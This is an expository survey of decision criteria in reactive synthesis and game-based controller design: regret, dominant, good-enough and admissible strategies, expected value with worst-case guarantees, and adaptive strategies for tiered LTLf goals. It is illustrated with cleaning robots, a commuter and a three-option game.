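When the opponent repeats its choices, the agent learns from each reply how the opponent will behave at that position for the rest of the game, so the algorithm has to track everything the agent has learned. Hunter and colleagues recommend this model for environments that are fixed but partly unknown, such as a road network with some roads closed by snow. A driver who wants to lose as little as possible compared with someone who knew the closures is minimizing regret against such an opponent. An opponent that fixes its sequence of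 choices in advance is a good model for disturbances that do not react to the system, such as gusts of wind. It also fits the version of the three-option game in which the environment chooses one reply before play.

A designer who knows the opponent's payoffs can narrow down the opponent's strategies further by assuming that the opponent also minimizes regret. Filiot and colleagues compute the result of repeating this reasoning, an idea from Halpern and Pass. In their five-round centipede game, two players take turns either to stop or to continue, and both do better if play goes on for a while. In the only Nash equilibrium, play stops at once and the players take losses of 5 and 7. If each minimizes regret and expects the other to do so, they continue almost to the end and take losses of 1 and 3.

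### Dominant strategies

For a goal that is either met or missed, a strategy's regret is either 0 or 1. If no strategy has regret 0, they all have regret 1 and the rule excludes none of them. In the example with two vacuums and only enough charge to try one, the regret is 1 whether the strategy is to try the reliable vacuum, try the faulty one or leave both off.

A strategy with regret 0 is called dominant. If any agent strategy would meet the goal against a given environment strategy, a dominant strategy meets it too. Being dominant is much stronger than being undominated, because a dominant strategy does at least as well as every other agent strategy against every environment strategy.

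Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, in *Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies* (2023), prove that a dominant strategy exists exactly when one of three conditions holds after every history at which the agent has to move: the agent can force success, it could have forced success earlier, or at most one move leaves success possible but uncertain. If two moves left success possible but uncertain, one environment could allow success only after the first move and another only after the second, so neither move would be best against both environments.

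Suppose a robot on continuous duty can clean one of two rooms per round, and must clean each room in the same round it gets dirty. At the start of every round, the environment dirties one or both rooms. The robot cannot guarantee success, because it fails as soon as both rooms get dirty in the same round. But when only one room is dirty, the robot must clean it to keep any chance of success, so always doing so is a dominant strategy.

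Aminof and colleagues give a version of this example that also allows rounds in which neither room gets dirty. They call the same strategy dominant there, but their theorem implies that it is not. When neither room gets dirty, the robot can clean either one without failing. One environment then adds no more dirt if the robot picks the living room but dirties both rooms if it picks the bedroom, and another does the opposite.

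Any two dominant strategies succeed against the same environments, so the designer can use either. A dominant strategy stays dominant if the designer later adds an assumption about the environment, but a best-effort strategy may stop being best-effort.

If a dominant strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the dominant ones, so the algorithm from the previous section finds one. To check whether the strategy it returns is dominant, the designer searches the automaton for a reachable state where success is still uncertain and two different moves keep success possible. The strategy is dominant if no such state exists. The whole problem is complete for doubly exponential time.

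Without assumptions about the environment, dominant strategies that are not winning may be rare. Aminof and colleagues prove that they exist only if the environment can defeat the agent with a sequence of moves fixed in advance. This requirement no longer applies when assumptions rule out environments that ignore the agent's moves.

### Good-enough strategies

In *Good-Enough Synthesis*, Almagor and Kupferman (2020) set a weaker requirement by considering only environments that do not react to the agent. They call a sequence of environment moves hopeful if some sequence of agent moves, together with it, would meet the goal. A strategy is good-enough if it meets the goal on every hopeful sequence. The agent still sees the sequence only one move at a time.

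The cleaning robot is good-enough even when some rounds bring no dirt, because dirt that falls on a fixed schedule cannot depend on which clean room the robot visits. Good-enough strategies can also exist for goals that seem to require foresight. In one of Almagor and Kupferman's examples, an agent predicts the next state of a signal that turns on and off over an endless play. It must correctly predict "on" infinitely often and "off" infinitely often. Always predicting a change is good-enough. If the signal changes infinitely often, this strategy is right at every change and so meets the goal. If the signal changes only finitely often, no predictions could meet the goal.

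Damm and Finkbeiner had introduced an equivalent requirement in 2011 under the name "remorse-free dominance", and used it to build distributed systems one process at a time. *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)* (2022) explains that a requirement weaker than winning is useful there because a single process often has no winning strategy, since its success depends on what the others do. Aminof and colleagues object that considering only fixed sequences is a severe restriction. It is suitable for dirt or weather, which don't respond to the agent's moves, but an opponent or a customer usually does.

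Good-enough synthesis from a formula is also complete for doubly exponential time. Most of that time goes into translating the formula into a deterministic automaton. *The 2-Token Theorem* (2025) shows that if the specification is already a deterministic automaton, deciding whether a good-enough strategy exists takes at most polynomial space. The result covers parity automata, which read infinite traces and label their states with numbers called priorities. For any fixed number of priorities, the decision takes at most polynomial time.

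### Why the usual reduction fails on finite traces

Over infinite traces, Almagor and Kupferman reduce the problem to ordinary synthesis. If φ is the goal and O the set of variables that the agent controls, they look for a winning strategy for

(∃O. φ) → φ,

which means "if some choice of agent moves would satisfy φ with these environment moves, then φ holds".

Li, Turrini and colleagues show in *Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (2021) that this fails on finite traces. Suppose the environment controls i, the agent controls o, and the goal is ◇i ∧ ◇o. The hopeful sequences are those in which i comes on at some point, so turning o on once is good-enough.

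Suppose a strategy turns o on in the first step if i is on, and otherwise never turns it on. If i is off in the first step, no choice of o could satisfy the goal on that one-step trace, so the "if" part of the conditional is false and the conditional holds. Under the usual convention for finite traces, the agent wins as soon as any initial part of the play satisfies the formula, so it has already won. But if i comes on in the second step, the sequence was hopeful, and the strategy still fails to turn o on. The household robot used a similar loophole when it ended the play before the cat had moved.

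Li and colleagues repair the reduction by checking the goal on a finite trace but judging hopefulness over the whole infinite sequence of environment moves. The agent wins either by ending the play with the goal met or by playing forever on a sequence that never makes success possible. The result is a Büchi game, like the one Camacho and colleagues solve for assumptions.

Li and colleagues ran their tool on 1,911 specifications, with ten minutes for each. It found a good-enough strategy for 1,840 and showed that 49 have none. A rival method that translates the problem to infinite traces solved 1,141. Some of the 1,840 also have an ordinary winning strategy, but they do not count these separately, so the test measures speed rather than how often the weaker requirement helps.

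They also conjecture that good-enough strategies are the same as the context-aware maximin strategies of Camacho and colleagues when the goal is simply met or missed and there are no assumptions. They are right that every good-enough strategy is context-aware. If an agent can force success after some history, every continuation is hopeful, so a good-enough strategy must succeed on all of them. But the converse fails, because context-aware strategies always exist and good-enough ones sometimes don't. For example, a robot that never switches on its unreliable vacuum can be following a context-aware strategy, but not a good-enough one, since the vacuum might have worked.

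### Graded goals

For a graded goal, a dominant strategy must get the best achievable value against every environment strategy, and a good-enough strategy must get it on every fixed sequence. The three-option game has neither. Even if the environment's reply is the same for every option, the best result is 3 against a hostile reply and 10 against a lenient one. Only A, B-keep and B-take get 3, and only C gets 10. The agent must choose before it learns the reply, so its regret cannot be 0. If it saw the reply first, it could avoid regret by choosing A when the reply is hostile and C when it is lenient.

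Almagor and Kupferman also define a version in which the strategy must reach a threshold v on every sequence that permits v. If the reply is the same for every option, C satisfies this for v = 10, because only the lenient reply permits 10 and C reaches 10 there. C fails for v = 3, because the hostile reply permits 3 and C gets only 1. Lowering the threshold can make the task harder because more sequences permit the lower value, and the strategy must reach it on all of them.

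The same difficulty arises whenever the best move depends on later events. In another of Almagor and Kupferman's examples, an elevator controller's value depends on the longest wait, and the best route depends on requests that nobody has made yet. They suggest measuring the controller by the difference or ratio between its value and the best value possible for the same requests. Using the difference means minimizing regret against fixed sequences. With graded temporal goals this takes doubly exponential time, so the impossibility result for long-run averages does not apply here.

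### An option that nobody chooses

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that ranking options by regret can reverse the order of two of them when another becomes available, even if the new option is never chosen. We can illustrate this by adding a fourth option, D, to the three-option game. D ends with 9 after a hostile reply and 0 after a lenient one.

| Strategy | Independent replies: without D | Independent replies: with D | Same reply: without D | Same reply: with D |
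|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B-keep | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B-take | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| D | – | 10 | – | 10 |

D has the highest regret in both versions, so the rule never selects it. But adding D raises C's regret to 8, because C may end with 1 when D would have brought 9. The rule's choice then changes from C to a tie between A, B-keep and B-take if replies are independent, or to B-take if the reply is the same for every option. Under maximin, adding an option that isn't selected never changes the choice, because an option's guarantee doesn't depend on what else is available.

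A defender of regret can reply that D is relevant because regret measures missed opportunities and D creates a new one. An added option can change the ranking only if it would be strictly better than all the others against some environment strategy. Adding a dominated option has no effect, because it never raises the best available result.

This explains why the ranking changes but does not justify the change. C still beats B-take by 4 when both replies are lenient and loses to it by 2 when both are hostile, so a designer who switches from C to B-take has learned nothing new about either strategy.

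Another reply is that the rules of a game fix the available strategies, so no option can appear later. Hunter and colleagues, for instance, define regret relative to a given set of agent strategies. But designers choose which moves to model. An engineer who leaves out D as too risky gets C, while a colleague who includes D gets a different answer, even though the rule rejects D.

The dependence is easier to accept when somebody will actually make the comparison. If a building's owner judges an elevator by how much longer people waited than necessary, the designer has a reason to care about that excess wait, and a new route that could have shortened the wait changes the excess. A designer who cares only about the value of the finished trace has no such reason to let D affect the choice between B-take and C.

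## Expected value, with or without a guarantee

None of the rules so far accounts for how likely the environment's moves are. In the earlier example, a robot has two vacuums and enough charge to try only one. The first vacuum works 999 times in 1,000 and the second once in 1,000. Maximin, dominance and regret all permit trying either one, but a designer who knows the two frequencies would have the robot try the first. Expected value, the rule that Harsanyi preferred to maximin, gives the first vacuum 0.999 and the second 0.001.

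### Averages in place of minimums

To compute expected values, the designer needs a model of the environment that gives each of its moves a probability after every history. The model and a strategy σ together determine how likely each finished trace is, and the expected value of σ is

E(σ) = the sum, over all finished traces π, of the probability of π times value(π).

If a probabilistic model of the environment replaces the opponent, the game becomes a Markov decision process, in which the agent chooses its moves and the environment's moves are random. Backward induction changes only at the environment's turns, where v(h) is the probability-weighted average of the next histories' values instead of their minimum.

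In the three-option game, let p be the probability of a lenient reply. A and B-keep are worth 3 whatever p is. B-take is worth 3(1 − p) + 6p = 3 + 3p, and C is worth (1 − p) + 10p = 1 + 9p. B-take is better than A and B-keep for every p above 0, and C is better than B-take when p is above 1/3. At p = 1/2, B-take is worth 4.5 and C is worth 5.5.

If the environment is lenient after B with probability q and after C with probability r, the designer compares 3 + 3q with 1 + 9r. It makes no difference whether the two replies are independent, because the agent will only ever see one of them. (Minimax regret gave different numbers in the two cases.)

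The same switch occurs in an example from Almagor and Kupferman's *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments*. A hard drive has to close a connection in the first or second cycle, before it knows whether more data will arrive in the second. Closing early scores 1 if no data arrives and 0 if data arrives and is lost. Closing late scores 1 if data arrives and 1/2 if none does. If data arrives with probability p, closing early has expected score 1 − p and closing late has expected score (1 + p)/2, so closing early is better on average when p is below 1/3. Closing late has the better guarantee, 1/2 against 0, so the designer has to choose between the higher expected score and the better guarantee only when p is below 1/3.

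Almagor and Kupferman prove that maximizing the expected value of a graded temporal goal over infinite traces is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis. Once the automata are built, finding the best strategy takes time polynomial in their size.

### What a guarantee costs

A designer can also set a minimum first and then use the model. The mixed rule is to

maximize E(σ) among the strategies σ with gv(σ) ≥ t,

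where t is the value that the designer insists on. In the three-option game, t = 3 excludes C, and B-take is then the best choice for every p above 0. The exclusion costs nothing if p is at most 1/3. Above that it costs 6p − 2 on average, which is 1 at p = 1/2 and 3.4 at p = 0.9.

Another example from Almagor and Kupferman shows how a guarantee can lower the expected value in steps. A server sends four messages over a channel that is noisy with probability p in each cycle. An encoded message always arrives, but scores 3/4 because encoding carries a penalty. An unencoded message scores 1 if the channel is clear and 0 if it is noisy. The value of the play is the average of the four scores.

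| Messages encoded | Worst case | Expected value | Expected value at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 − p | 0.9 |
| Two | 3/8 | 7/8 − p/2 | 0.825 |
| All four | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |

When p is below 1/4, each improvement in the guarantee lowers the expected value. At higher values of p, encoding everything gives both the best guarantee and the highest expected value.

More knowledge about the environment can improve both columns. Suppose the channel can change only every second cycle, so the first and second cycles are alike, as are the third and fourth. The server can send the first message of each pair unencoded and encode the second only if the channel was noisy for the first. This strategy guarantees 3/8 and has an expected value of 1 − 5p/8, where p is now the chance that a pair is noisy. At p = 0.1 that is about 0.94, more than the server could expect before, even without a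 guarantee.

### Getting to work within an hour

Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, named this kind of problem "beyond worst-case synthesis". The designer supplies a game, a model of the environment and two thresholds, μ and ν. A solution is a strategy with finite memory that satisfies two conditions:

- every play has a value above μ, whatever strategy the environment uses;
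- the expected value against the model is above ν.

The model may give probability 0 to moves that the environment can make. These moves don't affect the expected value, but the first condition still covers them.

The main example is a commuter who has to reach work within 60 minutes and wants a short average journey. The car takes 33 minutes on average, but heavy traffic can make it take more than an hour. Cycling takes 45 minutes, so it always meets the limit. A better plan is to try the train, and to go home and cycle if it is delayed three times in a row. This never takes more than 58 minutes and averages about 37.45 minutes. The plan needs memory to count the delays, whereas optimizing only the average or only the worst case would need none.

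Bruyère and colleagues solve such problems in two stages. They first make a copy of each location for every possible number of minutes already used, and delete the copies from which the commuter cannot be sure of arriving in time. All the remaining routes stay within the limit, so they can then minimize the average time without considering it.

The number of copies grows with the value of the limit. Measuring the hour as 3,600 seconds instead of 60 minutes could multiply the work by 60, although the number is only two digits longer. The algorithm is therefore polynomial in the limit's value but not in its number of digits. Bruyère and colleagues prove that the combined problem is NP-hard, so a fully polynomial algorithm is unlikely, although each half of the problem has one on its own.

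For long-run averages, the agent cannot separate the two stages in this way. Instead, it follows the strategy with the best expected value for a fixed number of steps, then checks its running total. If the total is too low, it plays safely until it has made up the loss. Deciding whether a solution exists is in the same complexity class as the worst-case problem alone.

### Every play, or almost every play

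A slightly weaker guarantee holds with probability 1 rather than in every play. Almagor and Kupferman use this version when they add a threshold, and the problem remains complete for doubly exponential time.

The two versions can differ when play never ends. Suppose a scheduler scores 1 if every grant lasts two cycles and 2/3 if it lasts only one, but must never grant two cycles in a row if requests stop for good. A hostile environment can stop sending requests, so the scheduler can guarantee only 2/3. If every cycle brings a request with some fixed probability, requests stop for good with probability 0, and the scheduler can score 1 with probability 1.

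On finite traces, a guarantee that holds with probability 1 often holds in every play. If every play under a strategy ends, there are only finitely many such plays. If the model also gives every environment move a positive probability, each play has a positive probability, so a guarantee that holds with probability 1 cannot fail in any of them.

The household robot shows what happens when waiting is possible. It has cleaned the living room, and the cat leaves the bedroom with probability q in each round. If the robot waits up to n rounds before giving up, it guarantees 0.3 and has an expected value of

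1 − 0.7(1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.1, the expected value is about 0.915 for 20 rounds of waiting and 0.996 for 50. As with dominance, waiting a round longer is always better, so no strategy that Camacho and colleagues allow is best. Waiting without limit would raise the expected value to 1 but give up the guarantee, so a designer who insists on a guaranteed 0.3 has to set a deadline or settle for a strategy whose expected value is close enough to 1. The commuter doesn't have this problem because every delay uses up part of the hour.

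*Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (2025) makes the same distinction for window mean payoff, a measure for endless plays based on averages over short stretches as well as the long run. It compares guarantees that hold in every play, with probability 1, or with some chosen probability. If the guarantee is probabilistic, some strategies reach the target expectation exactly. If it must hold in every play, the method produces strategies that come as close to the target as the designer likes.

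*Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) replaces the expectation with a second threshold, which the agent should reach either with probability 1 ("almost-sure") or with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes ("limit-sure"). The robot can guarantee 0.3 and also reach a second threshold of 1 in the limit-sure sense, but not in the almost-sure sense.

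### An adversary who knows the model

An opponent can deliberately make the designer's model wrong. Suppose the designer records many plays, finds that nine replies in ten are lenient, and switches to C, which has an expected value of 9.1 at p = 0.9. An adversary who knows how the designer builds the model can be lenient while the designer records plays and hostile once the agent uses C. The agent then gets 1, whereas it would have got 3 with A.

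A guarantee limits this loss. The first condition in Bruyère and colleagues' definition covers every environment strategy, including one designed with full knowledge of the agent's model and program. Such an adversary can reduce the agent's result to the strategy's guaranteed value but no lower. If the maximin value is v and the designer requires a guarantee of t, the agent's result falls short of v by at most v − t.

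In the three-option game with t = 3, that difference is 0. It is larger for the commuter, because an adversary who controls the trains can make the journey take 58 minutes, compared with 45 minutes by bicycle.

The guarantee doesn't cover the expected value. At p = 0.9, B-take should average 5.7, but an adversary can make it end with 3 every time. A designer who promises a customer an average of 5.7 is therefore relying on the model being accurate.

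Mistakes in the model can also lower the average payoff. If the designer believes that p is 0.4 when it is really 0.2, maximizing expected value alone leads to C, which averages 2.8, while B-take would have averaged 3.6. With t = 3, this mistake has no effect, because B-take is the best permitted choice at both values of p.

### When only the possible moves are known

Sometimes the designer knows that the environment behaves randomly but doesn't know the probabilities. In *Beyond strong-cyclic*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues give an example in which someone offers an agent money to place one of two bets. The agent wants to win money, and each bet has some chance of winning, but the agent doesn't know which is more likely to win. It should accept and place either bet, because it cannot win if it refuses.

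A strategy is stochastic best-effort if, after every history it can reach, it succeeds with probability 1 when some strategy can, and otherwise keeps a positive probability of success when some strategy can.

A strategy that is optimal for one set of probabilities is also stochastic best-effort for those probabilities. For temporal goals, a finite-memory strategy that is best-effort for one set of probabilities is also best-effort for any other set that allows the same moves. A designer can therefore treat all possible moves as equally likely and compute an optimal strategy. Even if the estimated probabilities are wrong, the strategy is still best-effort, provided the model is right about which moves are possible.

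This result assumes that the possible moves depend only on the current state and the agent's action, and that their probabilities stay above some fixed minimum. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/3, an agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed with probability 1. But if the chance is 1/3 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/27 on the third and so on, the agent will probably never succeed.

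In *Stochastic Best-Effort Strategies for Borel Goals*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues define these strategies by dominance, comparing their probability of success under every set of probabilities that allows the same moves. They prove that an undominated strategy exists for every Borel goal, a very large class that includes all goals in temporal logic. Optimal strategies don't always exist, even when the probabilities are known. For example, an agent may have a single attempt whose chance of success keeps rising towards 1/2 as it waits, so waiting longer would always improve its chance. For goals in temporal logic, finding a stochastic best-effort strategy is complete for doubly exponential time.

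The rule permits a route on which a hostile opponent could delay the agent forever, even when a safe route exists. Faella found the same weakness in optimality against a random opponent. A designer who suspects hostility should use ordinary best-effort strategies instead. The rule also allows the robot to try either vacuum, so a designer who knows how often each one works still needs expected value to choose between them.

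A designer may know a range for each probability, which is more than knowing only which moves are possible but less than knowing the exact probabilities. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, maximize the lowest expected value over those ranges and use dominance to break ties. They tested this on a robot that crosses a slippery grid and has two ways to move in each direction: the first has a fixed chance of slipping, and the second has a chance that may be lower but is never higher. The two are equal in the worst case, but only the second is undominated.

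PRISM, a widely used analysis tool, chose the second kind of move in 21 to 23 percent of positions when the program listed it last, and in 85 to 90 percent when the program listed it first. A further pass that maximized the best-case result among the strategies with the best worst case raised the share to 100 percent. This pass roughly doubled the running time on small grids and increased it by about a tenth on the largest.

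### Hurwicz's weighting of worst and best

Hurwicz's rule uses the best case without needing any probabilities. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* presents it as a rule for cases where the evidence is too thin to assign any. The designer picks a number α between 0 and 1, which expresses optimism, and ranks each strategy by

α × its best outcome + (1 − α) × its worst outcome.

The rule is maximin when α = 0 and counts only the best outcome when α = 1. In the three-option game, A and B-keep score 3, B-take scores 3 + 3α and C scores 1 + 9α. These are the same formulas as for expected value, with α in place of p, so the rule selects C when α is above 1/3. If the designer first requires a guarantee of 3, the rule selects B-take for every α above 0.

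To apply the rule to a larger game, the designer can combine two computations from earlier sections. For each possible guarantee t, the first finds the positions from which the agent can force at least t. The second finds the highest value b that the agent could reach with a helpful environment without leaving those positions. The designer then picks the pair (t, b) with the highest αb + (1 − α)t. The agent plays toward b while the environment helps, and switches to the strategy that forces t if the help stops.

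The formulas for α and p agree in the three-option game only because no strategy there has more than two outcomes. Suppose the environment had 100 possible replies to C, of which 99 led to 1 and the other led to 10. With α = 1/2, C would still score 5.5 and B-take 4.5. If all 100 replies were equally likely, the expected value of C would be only 1.09.

The rule can also fail to exclude a dominated strategy. An option with payoffs of 1, 9 and 10 in three possible cases gets the same score as one with payoffs of 1, 1 and 10, although the first is never worse and is much better in the second case. Gaspars-Wieloch also notes that the rule can lead to illogical results, and proposes two procedures that combine it with Laplace's averaging. In these procedures, an extra parameter sets how wide a range of payoffs counts as relatively good or relatively bad, so the result no longer depends only on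 the best and worst payoffs.

Even with that repair, α differs from p in describing the designer's attitude rather than the environment. If 1,000 recorded plays contain only 200 lenient replies, a designer who had guessed p = 1/2 has reason to lower the estimate to about 0.2 and switch from C to B-take. A designer with α = 1/2 who sees the same records has no reason to change anything, because both replies are still possible.

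## Whether to give up guaranteed value for a better chance

In the three-option game, dominance permits both B-take, which guarantees 3 and can bring 6, and C, which guarantees 1 and can bring 10. Maximin excludes C. The two rules can conflict in this way only when values are graded. The designer then has to decide whether to accept a lower guarantee for a chance at a higher value.

### Three values for each history

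Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues (2016), in *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games*, work out exactly which strategies are undominated when payoffs are graded. They attach three numbers to every history h:

- the antagonistic value v(h) is the highest guarantee that any strategy has from h onwards, which is the number that backward induction computes;
- the cooperative value c(h) is the highest value that the agent can reach from h if the environment helps;
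- the antagonistic-cooperative value ac(h) is the highest value that the agent can reach with help while using a strategy that still guarantees v(h).

At the start of the three-option game, these are 3, 10 and 6. The 10 does not count towards ac(h) because the agent can reach it only through C, which does not guarantee 3.

Write c(σ | h) for the highest value that a strategy σ can end with after h, just as gv(σ | h) is the lowest. Theorem 11 of the paper assumes that some strategy attains v(h) after every history. It then says that σ is undominated if and only if one of two conditions holds at every history h that σ can reach and at which the agent has to move:

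1. c(σ | h) > v(h), or
2. gv(σ | h) = c(σ | h) = v(h) = ac(h).

Under condition 1, σ can still yield more than the agent could have guaranteed. Under condition 2, σ always yields exactly the highest value the agent could have guaranteed, and no strategy that guarantees this value could yield more.

| Strategy | History | Lowest outcome | Highest outcome | v(h) | ac(h) | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
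| A | start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | neither |
| B-keep | start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | neither |
| B-keep | B, lenient reply | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | neither |
| B-take | start | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| B-take | B, lenient reply | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| C | start | 1 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

B-take and C pass at every history where they have to move, and A and B-keep fail. This agrees with the direct comparison of the four strategies.

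A strategy that fails the test is dominated. If it meets neither condition at h, it can never end above v(h) from there. If it sometimes ends below v(h), the agent could switch at h to a strategy that guarantees v(h), which never does worse and sometimes does better. If it always ends with exactly v(h), then ac(h) must be higher than v(h), so the agent could switch to a strategy that still guarantees v(h) and can end with more.

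For the other direction, suppose σ passes the test and a rival strategy first departs from it at h. Under condition 1, the two moves lead to separate branches, so a single environment strategy can give σ more than v(h) and hold the rival to v(h) or less. The rival therefore does not dominate σ. Faella's proof used the same technique. Under condition 2, σ always gets v(h). The rival can end higher only by passing through a position from which the environment could have pushed it below v(h), so again it does not dominate σ.

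If the only values are 0 and 1, the theorem reduces to Faella's. When v(h) is 1, condition 1 cannot hold and the agent has to force a win. When v(h) is 0, condition 1 requires the strategy to have a chance of winning, and condition 2 applies only if no strategy has one.

Condition 1 does not involve the strategy's own guarantee, so C would remain undominated even if its hostile outcome were a loss of 1,000 and its lenient outcome only 3.01. Dominance rules out some cautious strategies, such as A, but does not limit how much guaranteed value a strategy may give up.

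### A risk the agent has to follow through

Whether a cautious move is acceptable can depend on what the agent gave up earlier. In an example from Brenguier and colleagues, the agent first chooses between two routes. One guarantees at least 5. The other guarantees only 3 and can lead to a fork, where the agent chooses between a bold branch and a cautious one. The bold branch can yield 9 but can also yield 2, while the cautious branch always yields more than 2 and at most 5.

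Taking the cautious branch is undominated if the game begins on the riskier route, but it makes the agent's strategy dominated if the agent chose that route over the safe one. The strategy can then yield at most 5 and may yield less, while the safe route always yields at least 5. An agent that gives up a guaranteed 5 must therefore be prepared to take the bold branch, because only the possible 9 can justify that. A test that looks only at the current position cannot detect that the strategy is dominated.

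A designer can still check a finite-memory strategy automatically. The method combines the strategy's memory states with the positions of the game, computes the values for every reachable combination, and tests the two conditions. This takes polynomial time when the payoff is, for example, the highest or lowest number seen during the play.

### When undominated strategies do not exist

Brenguier and colleagues prove that an undominated strategy exists if, after every history, some strategy attains the highest guarantee and some strategy attains the highest cooperative value. As long as a value above v(h) is possible, the strategy in their proof keeps the highest possible value within reach, even if this lowers the guarantee. When none is possible, it plays for the guarantee. In the three-option game, this strategy is C.

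They also describe a game in which every strategy is dominated. The agent can collect points for as long as it likes but keeps them only if it eventually stops. Stopping a little later is therefore always better, as with the robot waiting for the cat.

An infinite set of options can have the same effect without any waiting. *Characterizing cautious choice* (Mosquera, Borm and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which the chooser picks an integer a, nature picks an integer ω, and the payoff increases with a − ω but stays within fixed bounds. All options have the same worst case, so maximin permits them all, even though a + 1 does better than a for every ω. Mosquera and colleagues do not consider this a defect, because cautious choice aims to avoid disasters rather than to find the best option. That explains why maximin permits a, but it gives no reason to choose a, since a + 1 avoids disasters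 at least as well.

Even where an undominated strategy exists, it may not help, as with the robot that waits forever for the cat. Brenguier and colleagues give a similar example and point out that waiting forever does not dominate any of the strategies that stop. So a designer who keeps replacing each strategy with a better one never reaches an undominated strategy. *Beyond admissibility* (2018) proposes comparing chains of ever better strategies rather than individual strategies. One such chain consists of all strategies that wait n rounds and then stop.

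### Guarantee first, then upside

A designer who prefers B-take to both A and C can secure the guarantee first and only then look for the best chance of more. Brenguier and colleagues define a strategy of this kind by requiring, after every history h that it can reach,

gv(σ | h) = v(h) and c(σ | h) = ac(h).

B-take is the only strategy in the three-option game that meets both requirements. A keeps the guarantee of 3 but loses the chance of 6, and C gives up the guarantee. The paper proves that every strategy that meets both requirements is undominated, so such a strategy satisfies both maximin and dominance.

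Some games have no such strategy. One is an earlier section's variant of the three-option game, in which a lenient reply to B lets the agent take 6 or gamble on a last environment move that brings 5 or 100. At the start, ac(h) is 100, because playing B and then gambling still guarantees 3. After the lenient reply, the best guarantee rises to 6, and the agent can secure it only by taking the 6. So the agent must gamble to meet the requirement at the start, but must take the 6 to meet it after the reply. A designer who puts the guarantee first therefore still has to choose whether to protect the original 3 or the new 6.

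### Adaptive strategies for tiers of goals

The adaptive strategies of De Giacomo and colleagues resolve this clash by always protecting the newest guarantee. Each tier of the goal is an LTLf formula, and a trace that satisfies it also satisfies all the lower tiers. After each history, two tiers matter:

- the *winning* tier is the highest one that the agent can guarantee;
- the *winning-pending* tier is the highest one above it that the agent can keep possible while guaranteeing the winning tier.

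An adaptive strategy secures the guaranteed value, and its next move keeps a better outcome within reach. If there is no winning tier, the next move keeps the highest possible tier within reach.

In the earlier office example, the winning tier is at first the office alone, and the winning-pending tier is "office and laboratory, in any order". If the gates are open once the office is clean, the robot can guarantee that it will clean both rooms, so the rule then requires it to clean the laboratory.

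The top tier in this example requires the robot to clean the laboratory and have a clean office at some later step. The paper treats this tier as incompatible with cleaning the office first. That holds only if the formula records the act of cleaning and the robot can clean each room just once. Otherwise, the robot could clean the office, then the laboratory, then the office again.

Under this rule, the agent looks only one move ahead for the upside, so it may aim for a payoff that it will later refuse. If every payoff in the gambling variant has its own tier, the agent plays B because 100 is possible, but after a lenient reply it takes a guaranteed 6 instead. Even if another option has the same guarantee as B, yielding 3 after a hostile reply and 50 after a lenient one, the adaptive agent still plays B and can end with at most 6.

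#### Computing an adaptive strategy

The algorithm has three steps.

1. For each tier, solve the adversarial game and the cooperative game, as in best-effort synthesis.
2. For each pair of tiers i < j, find the positions from which the agent can guarantee tier i and keep tier j possible. Begin with the positions where the play has met both tiers. Add a position if the agent has a move after which some reply leads into the set, and every other reply leads either into the set or to a position where tier j is out of reach but the agent can still guarantee tier i.
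3. During play, look up the winning tier and the winning-pending tier for the current position, and make the move stored for that pair. If there is no winning-pending tier, follow the winning strategy for the winning tier. If there is no winning tier, follow the cooperative strategy for the highest tier still possible.

With n tiers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten tiers require 45 independent computations, which can run in parallel. A designer can also turn a graded goal into tiers of the form "worth at least b". A formula of length k then gives at most 2^k tiers and fewer than 4^k pairs, so the total time is still doubly exponential. De Giacomo and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how much computation the pairwise step takes in practice.

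The household game without a deadline is a counterexample to their theorem that an adaptive strategy always exists. Let the tiers be "one room clean" and "both rooms clean", and suppose the robot has cleaned the living room while the cat sits in the bedroom. An adaptive strategy does not allow the robot to stop, because it could wait one more round and still guarantee the lower tier. But if the cat never leaves, a robot that always waits never finishes the play and so meets neither tier.

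The algorithm makes the robot stop immediately. If the cat stays where it is, waiting leads back to the same position, which is not yet in the set for this pair of tiers, so step 2 never adds that position. The deadline suggested earlier solves this, because each round of waiting then leads to a new position with less time left.

### Leximin and the protective criterion

Adaptive strategies break ties between equal guarantees by looking at the best possible outcome. Two older rules look at the next-worst outcome instead.

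Leximin lists each strategy's outcomes against all environment strategies from worst to best. It ranks the strategy with the better worst outcome higher, and if those are equal, it compares the second-worst outcomes, and so on. In the three-option game, the lists are (3, 3, 3, 3) for A and B-keep, (3, 3, 6, 6) for B-take, and (1, 1, 10, 10) for C. C ranks last because its worst outcome is 1 rather than 3, and B-take ranks first because its third-worst outcome is 6, while A and B-keep have 3.

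The protective criterion comes from 1982 work by Barberà and Dutta on voters who want to protect themselves against the worst result. Barberà and Jackson (1988), in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*, characterized it as a general decision rule. It compares two strategies by their worst outcomes, ignoring every environment strategy against which they do equally well. B-take and A differ only when the reply to B is lenient, where B-take gets 6 and A gets 3. B-take and C differ everywhere, and their worst outcomes are 3 and 1, respectively. So this rule also selects B-take.

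With finitely many strategies on each side, both rules always select a strategy that is maximin and undominated. If one strategy dominates another, it does better wherever their outcomes differ, so its worst outcome in those cases is higher. A designer in such a game never has to give up guaranteed value to avoid a dominated strategy.

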